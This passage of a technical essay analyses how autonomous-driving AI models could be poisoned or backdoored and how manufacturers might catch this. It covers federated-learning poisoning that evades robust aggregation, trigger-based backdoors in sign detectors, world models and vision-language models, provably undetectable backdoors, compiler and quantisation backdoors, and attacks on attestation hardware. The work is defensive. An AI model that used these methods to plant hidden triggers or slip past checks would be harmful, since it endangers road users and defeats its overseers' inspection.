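Having people check every label would remove most of the benefit of automatic labelling. Checking only the rare and dangerous scenes, as Xu and colleagues recommend for other reasons, is more practical, and those scenes are where an attacker's clips are most likely to end up. Reviewers can catch a person labelled as a stop sign, but they will probably miss a small red patch in the corner of a correctly labelled frame.

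### Federated learning and robust aggregation

Tesla and Waymo describe collecting recordings and training on them centrally. In federated learning, where cars send back changes to the weights instead, the server takes the change Δᵢ from each of *n* cars and adds the average to the current weights θ:

θ_new = θ_old + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Sending model updates instead of video protects drivers' privacy but makes poisoning harder to investigate. The manufacturer has no video clips to inspect, and an attacker who controls a car can send any numbers, even ones that no video could have produced. Automatic labelling also moves into the car. *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* (2020) describes systems in which each participant uses the shared model to label its own data, so an attacker can change either those labels or the finished update.

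A plain average is easy to corrupt. Suppose 99 cars send updates that would raise a weight by 0.01 and one attacker sends −2. The average is −0.0101, so the weight falls across the whole fleet. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that extreme values can't dominate. The median of the same 100 numbers is still 0.01. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, and a method called Krum selects updates that are close to most of the others.

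All of these methods rely on most participants being honest. Higgins and colleagues warn that if attackers capture a large part of a fleet, the system may accept their false data because so many cars agree. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), flipping all the training labels on the 70 most accurate participants reduced average accuracy to 53%, about as good as guessing. An attacker might not know in advance which participants are the most accurate.

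### Can a small coalition corrupt the shared model?

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* claims that a coalition below a certain threshold cannot corrupt the shared model. That model detects false radio messages, but the same argument would apply to a driving model. The server uses Krum to exclude outlying updates, then takes the median of the rest. The paper contains no simulation or test of this. It also concedes that if the server combines updates region by region, an attacker could spread a coalition across regions, stay below the threshold in each, and still do serious damage overall.

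*Poster: FedWM-Guard* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) describes how attackers could avoid looking like outliers when they corrupt a world model that a fleet trains by federated learning. In what the paper calls imagination poisoning, compromised cars send updates that barely change the model's predictions for the next moment but corrupt its predictions several steps ahead, perhaps only on a certain route or when a trigger appears. The attackers can split one harmful change among several cars so that each update looks normal. They can also exploit delays. Some honest cars finish training late and send updates based on an older model, which differ more from the rest. The server has to tolerate these larger differences, so it can miss a harmful update that differs by a similar amount.

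A rough calculation shows why the median doesn't rule this out. Suppose 90 honest cars send values for one weight that follow a bell curve, and ten attackers all send values slightly below the middle, where they don't stand out. The median of all 100 values then has only about 44% of the honest values below it, a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations. After 20 rounds in the same direction, the shift could add up to almost three standard deviations. Training on the honest cars' recordings would normally pull the weight back as predictions got worse. But if the change matters only when a rare trigger is present, recordings without that trigger won't correct it.

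The claim that a small coalition cannot corrupt the model is too strong. Krum and the median should stop a few cars from ruining it with extreme updates, but nobody has shown that they stop patient attackers whose updates stay within the normal range. Imagination poisoning is also unproven in practice, since Liu and Papadimitratos have so far published only a plan for testing it.

*Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* comes closest to testing this, with a simulation of 240 devices that used only synthetic data. With no attackers, the detector trained with each method caught about 90% of intrusions. When a fifth of the participants were malicious, the detector trained with a trimmed mean caught 72%, and the one trained with the paper's own design, which also checks each device's recent behaviour and tests each update on held-out data, caught 84%. Even so, that design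 accepted 18.7% of the malicious updates and rejected or gave less weight to about 11% of the honest ones. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports both 69% and 61% for plain averaging under the same attack. Its conclusion that robust aggregation is not enough by itself still seems right, because a trimmed mean only guards against updates that are statistically unusual.

FedWM-Guard, the defence that Liu and Papadimitratos propose, would look at what an update does. The server first checks that the update is recent and comes from a known car, and limits how much any one car can change. It then applies the update to a copy of the model, runs the copy on driving scenarios that it keeps secret, and computes a score:

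V = w₁L + w₂D + w₃S + w₄U

*L* is the error in short-range predictions, *D* the distance between long-range predictions and those of a trusted model, *S* the violation of safety margins, and *U* the disagreement among several models. The server learns the factors *w* from examples of honest and deliberately poisoned updates, and rejects an update whose score is too high. To catch attackers who work together, it tests the combined model on the same scenarios before adopting it. Cars later compare the model's predictions with what happened. If the predictions keep being wrong, a separate controller restricts the car's actions, and the server adds a similar scenario to its secret tests.

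Testing each update on secret scenarios suits the threat better than comparing weights, but the scenarios have to include something close enough to the attacker's trigger. The server may also reject updates from honest cars that drive in unusual conditions, whose recordings could be the most valuable for safety. Testing each update separately also conflicts with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects each car's private details by showing the server only the combined result. The zero-trust design includes both secure aggregation and a check on each update, while Liu and Papadimitratos list the conflict as an open problem.

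## Can a hidden fault be found before the model is signed?

If poisoned recordings get past the checks on incoming data, the manufacturer has one more chance to catch the resulting fault, after training ends and before anyone signs the model. Engineers can then run the finished model on any input they like. They routinely find ordinary faults this way, but a backdoor is much harder to find because the attacker chose the conditions under which it appears.

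A backdoored model f̃ matches a clean model *f* on almost every input and gives the attacker's chosen output *y\** when the trigger is present:

f̃(x) ≈ f(x) for an ordinary scene x

f̃(x with trigger) = y\*

Training spreads this rule over weights the model also uses for its ordinary tasks. Recordings of ordinary driving don't contain the trigger, so the two models score about the same on them.

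### A sticker on a stop sign

Research on backdoors in neural networks largely goes back to *BadNets* (2017). Its traffic-sign experiment used Faster R-CNN, the type of detector later used as AdaptAV's oracle. The dataset had 8,612 images of American signs, grouped into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The team pasted a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto signs in copies of the training images. They relabelled the marked stop signs as speed limits and trained the network as usual.

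The three resulting networks misclassified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On unmarked signs, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network. The team also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The average accuracy hid a drop on speed-limit signs. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%, which a tester who checked each group separately might have questioned. The drop was less than four points with the flower, and few testers would investigate that.

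The backdoor also partly survived retraining. The experiment simulated a second user who downloads the American network and retrains its last three layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network classified ordinary Swedish signs slightly more accurately than a clean network did (74.9% against 72.7%), but it was less accurate on signs with the trigger (61.6% against 70.2%). A manufacturer that starts each retraining from the previous weights could carry an old backdoor forward in the same way.

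### Triggers for driving models

Later attacks target models that do more than recognise signs. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text, such as a description of a hazard and a suggested action. An end-to-end driving agent uses a single network to turn its view of the surroundings into steering and acceleration.

| Work | Model | Trigger | What the model then does | Success |
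|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | Sign detector | Sticker on a stop sign | Reports a speed limit | 90–94% |
| Shuai and colleagues | World model that feeds a path planner | Oncoming rider in a yellow helmet | Predicts that the rider vanishes | 92.5% |
| *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* | Vision-language model, two sizes | Graffiti on a wall plus an instruction in another language | Puts the attacker's content in its answer | 87% and 90% on average |
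| *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* | End-to-end agent in a simulator | Two cars making a set manoeuvre nearby | Turns sharply left | 56–100% of journeys failed |

The success rates are not directly comparable, since some count wrong answers and others count failed journeys. The clean end-to-end agent failed up to 23% of journeys even with no trigger present. It also received tidy measurements from the simulator instead of camera images, which probably made the other cars' movements easier to learn. The world model's backdoor worked best when the rider was visible in all four input frames. The rate at which the rider vanished and the planned path stayed unsafe fell from 86% to 65% when the test allowed the rider to be missing from some frames.

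The graffiti attack combines two harmless conditions, graffiti and Chinese instructions, into a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. A team might test plenty of each without ever combining them. The backdoor activated by accident in 0.19% of cases for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

Other attackers might prefer a trigger that turns up by itself. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) considers a supplier whose model recommends accelerating when a football appears in the street, where a child may be running after it. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections as the trigger. A common trigger does more harm than a rare one when the attacker is absent, but testers are also more likely to come across it.

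Testers might find a backdoor through inputs that resemble its trigger, as when a rider in blue sometimes set off the world model's backdoor. An attacker who can add training data can prevent most of these false activations. In the first version of the attack on the end-to-end agent, harmless movements by other cars that resembled the trigger made between 78% and 100% of journeys fail. The researchers then added examples of those movements with correct driving, and the failure rate dropped to 13% or less.

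A backdoor can also make a model complete the attacker's task, not just fail at its own. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* reports a method that made a robot do this in 78% of trials, compared with 15.5% for the strongest earlier attack. For a car, the comparable danger would be a model that steers along a path and into a lane that the attacker chose.

### What 230,000 tests can rule out

Tesla reports over 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities without a safety-critical event. Suppose each test had the same chance *p* of such an event, independently of the others. The chance of *n* tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

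(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

With *n* = 230,000, the bound is 0.0013%, or about one test in 77,000.

The tests were not independent, however. They came from 611 drives over six fixed routes between June and November 2025, so each drive supplied about 380 tests and the cars met the same roundabouts again and again. If everything within one drive tends to go right or wrong together, the number that counts is closer to 611, and the bound is about one drive in 200. For a seventh city, the evidence is thinner still. Treating the six routes as a random sample of city routes gives

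1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

as the upper bound on the share of routes that would produce such an event in comparable testing. Tesla itself notes that the routes are meant to stress the system and are not statistically representative.

Tesla's results also describe a car with a trained safety driver, who stepped in during more than 2,200 failed tests, about 1% of the total. Tesla counted none of these as safety-critical, but nobody knows how each would have ended without a driver. If Tesla changed the model during those six months, no single version went through all the tests.

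Even 230,000 truly independent tests would provide almost no evidence about whether a model has a backdoor. The bound applies only to the mix of conditions on those routes. If the trigger never occurred there, a clean model and a backdoored one would have produced the same record, so an engineer who put the chance of a backdoor at one in a thousand before the tests should not change that estimate afterwards. A trigger that occurs by chance in one test in ten million would have had only a 2.3% chance of appearing in any of the 230,000.

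Testers can't realistically find a backdoor by simulating every possible trigger. A sticker made of 64 squares, each black or white, has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A backdoor usually also reacts to patterns close to its trigger, which shortens the search, but testers don't know whether to look for a sticker, a helmet or a manoeuvre.

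### Searching inside the model

Engineers who have the weights can do better than guessing. In trigger reconstruction, a program works backwards from each output the model can give and looks for the smallest change that would produce it. For a sign classifier *f* and a suspect class *t*, the program adjusts a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which sets where the pattern covers the image, to minimise

Σ loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ|m|

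The sum runs over a set of clean images *x*. The first term falls as the model assigns more of them to class *t*, and the second penalises a large mask. Making the model read every sign as a speed limit normally takes a big change to the images. If a patch of a few pixels is enough for one class and for no other, that class probably has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a method published in 2019, made this approach well known.

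This method suits sign classifiers with a few dozen classes and a small fixed sticker as the trigger. An attacker can evade it with a larger trigger or one spread across the image, because the backdoored class then no longer stands out. A path planner has no list of classes to check, and its trigger can be other cars' movements rather than a patch of pixels. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* notes that most existing defences assume static triggers and cannot be applied directly to its attack.

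Another approach is to examine a model's activations, the values that its artificial neurons compute for a given input. The traffic-sign networks in *BadNets* had three groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. A defender who still has the training data can compare the activations of all examples with the same label. Stop signs that carry the trigger and are labelled as speed limits may form a separate cluster, because the network used different features to classify them.

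An attacker who controls training can also suppress this difference. Tan and Shokri showed that adding a penalty whenever activations for triggered and clean inputs differ produces a backdoor that leaves little trace in the layer the defender inspects. Someone who only uploads poisoned clips can't add this penalty, so inspection should work better against a dishonest car owner than against an intruder in the training cloud.

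Engineers can also try to remove a backdoor they haven't found. Pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. Fine-tuning trains the model a little further on data the defender trusts. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in 2018 that an attacker can defeat pruning by placing the backdoor in neurons that ordinary inputs also activate, and they recommended combining pruning with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone may leave part of the backdoor, as happened with the Swedish signs. Pruning can also remove neurons the model needs, because a neuron that stays inactive through thousands of clean scenes might be the one that recognises a rare hazard, such as a wheelchair on a motorway.

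The experiments with the end-to-end agent tested two defences during training. One smoothed the vehicles' recorded movements. This cut the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the backdoor made the agent brake, but every journey still failed when the backdoor made it turn left. The other defence, DP-SGD, limits how far any one example can shift the weights and adds random noise. The failure rate stayed at 100%, probably because the poisoned examples didn't shift the weights unusually far.

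These methods are still worth using because they make attacks harder and can catch a careless attacker. But a clean result means only that the model has no backdoor of a kind the tool can find.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models, better tools cannot find a hidden fault. In the paper, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier f̃ and keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, the trainer can take any input *x* and quickly compute a slightly altered *x′* that the classifier gets wrong. The two main results differ in what the inspector can see.

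The first covers an inspector who can run the model but not look inside it. It applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The trainer adds a hidden check that treats some barely noticeable details of the input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its answer. Finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would mean forging a signature, so no efficient program can do it. Digital signatures, which protect an update on its way to the car, can therefore also hide a backdoor inside it. However, someone who could read the model might notice the signature check.

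The second result covers an inspector who has everything, including the weights and the training data. Let *D* be any inspection program that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. If *D* runs in a reasonable time, then

|Pr[D(f̃) = 1] − Pr[D(f) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

where *f* comes from honest training, and "negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than any fixed power of the problem size. The program raises the alarm about as often for clean models as for backdoored ones. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and the prescribed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training.

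This guarantee holds for two simple kinds of model. The first is Random Fourier Features, a method that passes the data through fixed random functions and trains only what comes after them. Its proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, an assumption that some post-quantum signatures also rely on. The second is a network with a single hidden layer and random weights. Its proof assumes that nobody can efficiently find a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

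Driving models are neither of these, so the theorem does not show that a car could contain an undetectable backdoor of this strength. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that in the Random Fourier Features construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. The key therefore gives the trainer no special power.

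Their own result extends to deep networks and drops the limit on the inspector's computing power. It concerns the reverse kind of error, in which two very different inputs produce almost the same output. The trainer plants a secret vector *z* in the network *M* such that, for every input *x*,

‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ

for a very small δ. A monitoring system with this flaw might miss a large change in front of it. The weights of the honest and the backdoored networks have nearly the same statistical distribution, so even unlimited computing could barely tell them apart. Without *z*, finding any such pair of inputs is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

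The network has to meet strict conditions, though. Its first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and never changes in training, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Detectors such as those in AdaptAV do not meet the first condition, because they learn their first layer from data. Two other papers study networks closer to those used in practice. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) hides a backdoor in already trained image classifiers and proves that efficient programs cannot detect it, under a computational assumption. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) works with modern classifiers and reports that its backdoor survived several defences in experiments, but offers no proof.

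To use any of these constructions, an attacker must control the training run or the finished weights. Poisoning a few clips does not guarantee that a backdoor will stay hidden, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through data alone are probably detectable in principle. The proofs therefore matter most where a manufacturer buys a pre-trained model or pays another company to train one. If the buyer cannot establish that the model is safe by examining it, it has to check how the supplier made it, including where the random numbers came from.

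### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their answer to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on an old way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks for

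(x + u) + (y − u)

which takes three calls to the program. Each call now concerns numbers that look random, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The same idea works against a backdoor because the attacker chooses the input but not *u*. The defender runs the model only on random inputs, which should not trigger the backdoor, instead of on the doctored input, and then combines the answers. The defender doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor.

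The combining step depends on a known structure in the correct answers. The proofs cover true labels that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a comparable rule for using the answers for random other scenes to work out whether a street scene contains a cyclist. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence, and for driving models the approach is so far only a research direction.

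A simpler idea is to add random noise to several copies of each camera image and take the majority answer. The 2022 paper proves that this neutralises a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's change can be and adds somewhat more noise than that. But an attacker who knows the planned noise level can use a bigger trigger. Even a yellow helmet or a Post-it note is so large a change that noise strong enough to hide it would also hide pedestrians.

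### The tested model and the shipped model

Everything so far assumes that the engineers examine the model the cars will run, but they may have examined it before quantisation, which converts its numbers to a lower precision for the car's chip, for example from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. Pruning can shrink the model further. A compiler then translates the result for one particular chip, merging and reordering calculations.

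Accuracy tests hardly reveal these changes. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) cites an image classifier that engineers compressed to a 49th of its size with only a 0.33% loss in accuracy. Similar average accuracy doesn't guarantee similar behaviour in rare scenes, and an attacker can exploit the rounding.

Suppose two weights, +0.151 and −0.149, carry the signal from a trigger to the same neuron. They nearly cancel, so the trigger's total effect is 0.002. If quantisation rounds weights to the nearest tenth, they become +0.2 and −0.1, and the effect is 0.1, fifty times as large. An attacker who controls training can arrange many weights this way, so that the trigger does nothing in the full-precision model but takes effect after rounding.

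Tian and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in 2021 for both quantisation and pruning. Leading detection tools found no backdoor in their full-size models, but the backdoor became effective once someone compressed the model. That person can be honest and use a standard tool. In 2022, Clifford and colleagues moved the attack to the compiler. Their ImpNet backdoor enters during compilation, so it is absent from the training data and from the weights that engineers inspect before compiling. The attacker must corrupt the compiler, which is harder than corrupting a training set, but many manufacturers may use the same compiler.

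A manufacturer should test the final compiled file and sign that same file. A company with three generations of chips on the road has three files to test. For each file, it could run the full set of simulations on software that reproduces the chip's arithmetic exactly, then repeat a smaller set on the real chip.

Engineers still need to examine the full-precision model, because trigger reconstruction relies on following small changes through the network, which is difficult once the weights are coarse integers. They should search both versions and compare their outputs on the same scenes, checking the largest differences as well as the average. Even so, the comparison would reveal a dormant backdoor only if one of the scenes contained its trigger.

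Zecheng He and colleagues developed a technique for customers who run models on somebody else's cloud, and it could also help when the car does the last compilation step itself. They construct "sensitive samples", inputs chosen so that even a slight change in the weights visibly changes the output. With fewer than ten of these, they detected over 99% of tampered models without access to the weights. A car could run such samples after compiling and compare the results with the manufacturer's. Harmless rounding differences between chips would also change the outputs, so engineers would have to allow some tolerance, and a careful attacker might keep the effects of tampering within it. For a driving model, compiling at the factory and shipping the finished file is the safer choice.

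## How can training and release in the cloud be made checkable?

A manufacturer may test a compiled model and sign exactly that file, but an ordinary update gives the car no evidence of this, or of which data and code produced the weights. Several tools are designed to supply this evidence, and the simplest is a signature on the model itself.

### What a model signature states

A model is usually a bundle of files, with the weights in one and settings or processing steps in others. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a program for signing such bundles in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, lists every file with its hash and puts one signature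 on the whole list:

M = (name₁, H(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ))

σ = Sign(*sk*, M)

The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's own files. To verify a model, a program checks the signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the signed list of hashes. A manufacturer with three generations of chips could put the hashes of all three compiled files in one list, and each car would need to hash only the file for its own chip.

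NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* gives a worked example of verifying DashCamNet, a detector for dashboard-camera images. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover training, optimisation or packaging. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, warns of this gap and, in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), recommends signing as early as possible, ideally when training ends, and again at publication.

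A signed statement can also cover more than a file's hash. CoSAI's paper describes provenance claims, about the process and inputs that produced a model, and property claims, such as a test score. The signature shows who made a claim but not whether it is true. According to the paper, signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. The backdoored traffic-sign networks in *BadNets* could have carried valid signatures and truthful statements of their accuracy on unmarked signs.

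### Logs that expose secret signatures

Someone who steals a signing key can use it without the owner noticing. A transparency log makes this harder by recording every signing event in a list that anyone with access can read and nobody can edit undetected. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a version for models in which the training job proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The company therefore has no long-lived signing key to steal. The signature and certificate go into the log, and the model is distributed with a proof that the log contains them.

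The proof is short because the log combines its entries' hashes in pairs repeatedly until a single hash remains. Showing that one entry is among *n* takes about log₂ *n* hashes. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, which any driving computer could check.

Reviewers can detect a rogue release by comparing the log entries with the releases the company intended, but the log doesn't prevent one. A car that installs an update within the hour may be running the model before anyone checks. A staged rollout would give reviewers more time. An intruder who controls the training job is harder to spot, because the certificate authority will issue a certificate in the job's name and the log entry will look normal.

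### A signed chain from dataset to compiled file

in-toto, the tool to which Uptane refers manufacturers for build security, records the steps before the final signature. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, describe two kinds of signed file. The project owner signs a layout, which names each step, the keys that may sign for it, how many signers it needs, and which files may go in and come out. Whoever carries out a step, whether a person or a server, then signs a link, which records the command and the hashes of the files used and produced.

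The verifier checks the signatures and the layout's expiry date, then checks that nothing changed between steps:

H(file that step *i* produced) = H(file that step *i* + 1 used)

The paper's own example is a small program written in C. A layout for a driving model might look like this:

| Step | Who signs | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Data server | Uploaded clips, selection program | Chosen clips |
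| Label | Labelling server, and a reviewer for rare scenes | Chosen clips, labelling model | Labelled dataset |
| Train | Training cluster | Labelled dataset, approved code, starting weights, random seed | Full-precision weights |
| Inspect | Security team | Full-precision weights | Report on the search for backdoors |
| Compile | Two build servers | Full-precision weights, compiler, rounding settings | One file for each chip |
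| Test | Two test engineers | Compiled files, test scenarios | Results for each file's hash |
| Release | Release manager | Compiled files, both reports | Package for Uptane's Image repository |

Verification checks that the signed model is the one that was tested. If the release manager picks the wrong file, its hash won't match the one in the test results, and verification fails. The training step's inputs must also include the augmentation code and the random seed so that an investigator can recreate the augmented images.

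The harm from a stolen key depends on which step it signs. Someone with the test engineers' keys can report a pass for a model that failed. Someone with the build servers' keys can substitute a compiled file and write a record to match. The owner's layout key is the most dangerous to lose, because a thief can use it to rewrite the whole chain. Torres-Arias and colleagues estimate that their three deployments would have addressed between 83% and 100% of the past attacks they studied, but those attacks targeted ordinary software, not training data.

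The SolarWinds attack shows the need for the two build servers specified in the table. The compromised server could have recorded accurate hashes of both the clean source code and the backdoored program. A second, independent server would have built a different program from the same source, and the mismatch would have stopped the release. This comparison is harder to apply to training, because two untampered runs rarely produce identical weights.

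### Should the car check the whole chain?

An ordinary Uptane update doesn't include in-toto's records. Scudo is a design that joins the two systems, and the plan for who should check the records has changed. *Scudo* (Moore, Sirish and Delong, 2022), a proposal that the Uptane project accepted, called for capable ECUs to verify the full records themselves. For cars without such an ECU, the Image repository could verify the records and send a signed summary. The proposal called this a "stop-gap" because it made the repository a single point of failure.

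*Securing Automotive Software Supply Chains* (Moore, Yelgundhalli and Cappos, 2024) uses a stronger version of the stop-gap as its main design. Three verifiers on separate servers check the full records, one at the Image repository, one at the Director, and one at the gateway that sends updates to cars. The second and third also check the summaries from the verifiers before them. The car receives three signed summaries and rejects the update if one is missing or refers to a different file.

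Moore and colleagues tested Scudo with Toradex, a company that makes small embedded computers, using a 187 MiB operating-system image. The metadata sent to each device grew from 298 to 965 KiB, which was only 0.5% of the download. Each verifier needed about 1.3 seconds on a laptop processor. The device took 0.21 seconds to check the summaries, compared with 37 seconds for the full records. They conclude that full checking on the vehicle is inefficient and largely unnecessary.

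Efficiency is a convincing objection for a door controller but a weak one for a driving computer. The 37 seconds were measured on a small embedded board, and a computer that runs neural networks on live video should come much closer to the laptop's 1.3 seconds. Even 37 seconds would matter little in an installation that keeps a Tesla parked for half an hour. The amount of data isn't a serious obstacle either. Toradex's repository held 41 MiB of in-toto records for 204 images, or about 0.2 MiB per image.

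Whether the car needs the full check depends on the repositories. Scudo assumes that at least one of the three verifiers is honest, since an honest verifier can block a bad update by withholding its summary. The car can't tell a true summary from a false one, so if attackers control all three verifiers, it will accept whatever they approve. Separate servers help, but one manufacturer may well run all three with the same administrators and verification program. A stolen administrator password or a bug in that program could then compromise all three. A full check on the driving computer would at least catch a false summary, and there seems little reason to leave it out.

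Neither version can detect a false record signed by someone authorized to sign it. Toradex's layout did not yet protect against a compromised build server. Moore and colleagues leave that protection to later additions, such as independent rebuilding.

### Confidential computing for the training step

An intruder who controls the training cluster can run an altered program and sign a link that names the approved one. Confidential computing, which the AdaptAV paper mentions as an option for protecting video, uses hardware to prevent this. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software the machine loaded at launch. The signature can be traced to a key from the chip's maker.

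A manufacturer could use it for a training run as follows:

1. Engineers review the training program and record its hash.
2. The cloud starts the program in a protected virtual machine, and the main processor and the graphics processors (GPUs) each produce an attestation.
3. The manufacturer's key server compares the attestations with the recorded hash and, if they match, releases the key that decrypts the training data.
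4. The program hashes the data, trains the model, hashes the weights and signs the link with a key that exists only inside the protected machine.

The fourth step is essential because an attestation describes the software present at launch and says nothing about data that arrives later.

How much protection slows training depends mainly on how much data the GPUs exchange, because they must encrypt everything they send each other. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger messages cut the GPT-2-XL figure to about three times. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured much smaller slowdowns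 on eight newer GPUs in one server. Two of their training runs took 11% and 13% longer, and a third, with lower-precision numbers, took 24% longer. The two teams trained different models in different ways, so the improvement isn't all due to better hardware. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across several servers, which the largest driving models probably need, or test whether the protection holds.

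Thomaz, Barry and colleagues (2025) apply trusted computing to the delivery of updates, but not to training, in *End-to-end trusted computing architecture for vehicular over-the-air updates*. Their design uses Intel SGX, which protects a single program on a processor, and ARM TrustZone, which divides a chip into a normal and a secure part. It aims to keep updates secret and unaltered even if an attacker has administrator rights, and they report low delays.

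### Forged attestations

Researchers broke these protections repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Three of the attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. In the first, Battering RAM, a team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used the board to manipulate electrical signals and reach protected memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) worked out an Intel attestation key just by observing encrypted memory traffic. The servers they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so the team could build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them while the processor computed a signature. With the key, they could sign false attestations for any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running programs with no protection, by presenting an attestation from a different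 machine.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on processors that can't detect when encrypted memory is out of date. The researchers' board makes a memory write fail and suppresses the error message, so the processor later reads the old contents as if they were new. On servers with Intel TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, they used this to replace the launch measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then issued a valid attestation for their machine. A doctored training program in the cloud could pass as the approved one in the same way.

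AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, has also failed against attackers who never touch the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack in which malicious start-up firmware diverts the chip's internal traffic. The table that guards protected memory is never properly set up, but the chip reports success. AMD has released firmware updates. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a later attack that misdirects the same traffic in a different way, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD chip.

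| Attack | What it breaks | Access needed | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older memory | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access and a modified operating system | Under $1,000 |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the start-up firmware | None |
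| Mior (September 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software | None |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and SGX; AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent | One brief visit, then control of the server's software | $159 |

The chipmakers don't regard the physical attacks as failures of their products. Intel replied to Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix for TEE.fail. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies say DDRop is outside their threat models too. This position is consistent, but it undercuts the promise that customers don't have to trust the cloud provider, because the provider's technicians have physical access to the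 servers.

A car manufacturer can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from listed processors in data centres it knows, as Chuang and colleagues also suggest. A key stolen from a hobbyist's server would then be useless, though a technician in a listed data centre could still fit an interposer. Confidential computing still helps against someone who has only a stolen password for the manufacturer's cloud account, because that person doesn't control the server's firmware or memory slots. But if the password also lets them change the training program before engineers record its hash, the hardware will produce a valid attestation for the altered program.

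### Repeating the training

Another way to check a training run is to repeat the calculation on a machine that the trainer doesn't control. In proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals as θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and records which examples it used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from θₜ, and compares its own result θ′ with the trainer's:

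‖θ′ₜ₊₁ − θₜ₊₁‖ ≤ δ

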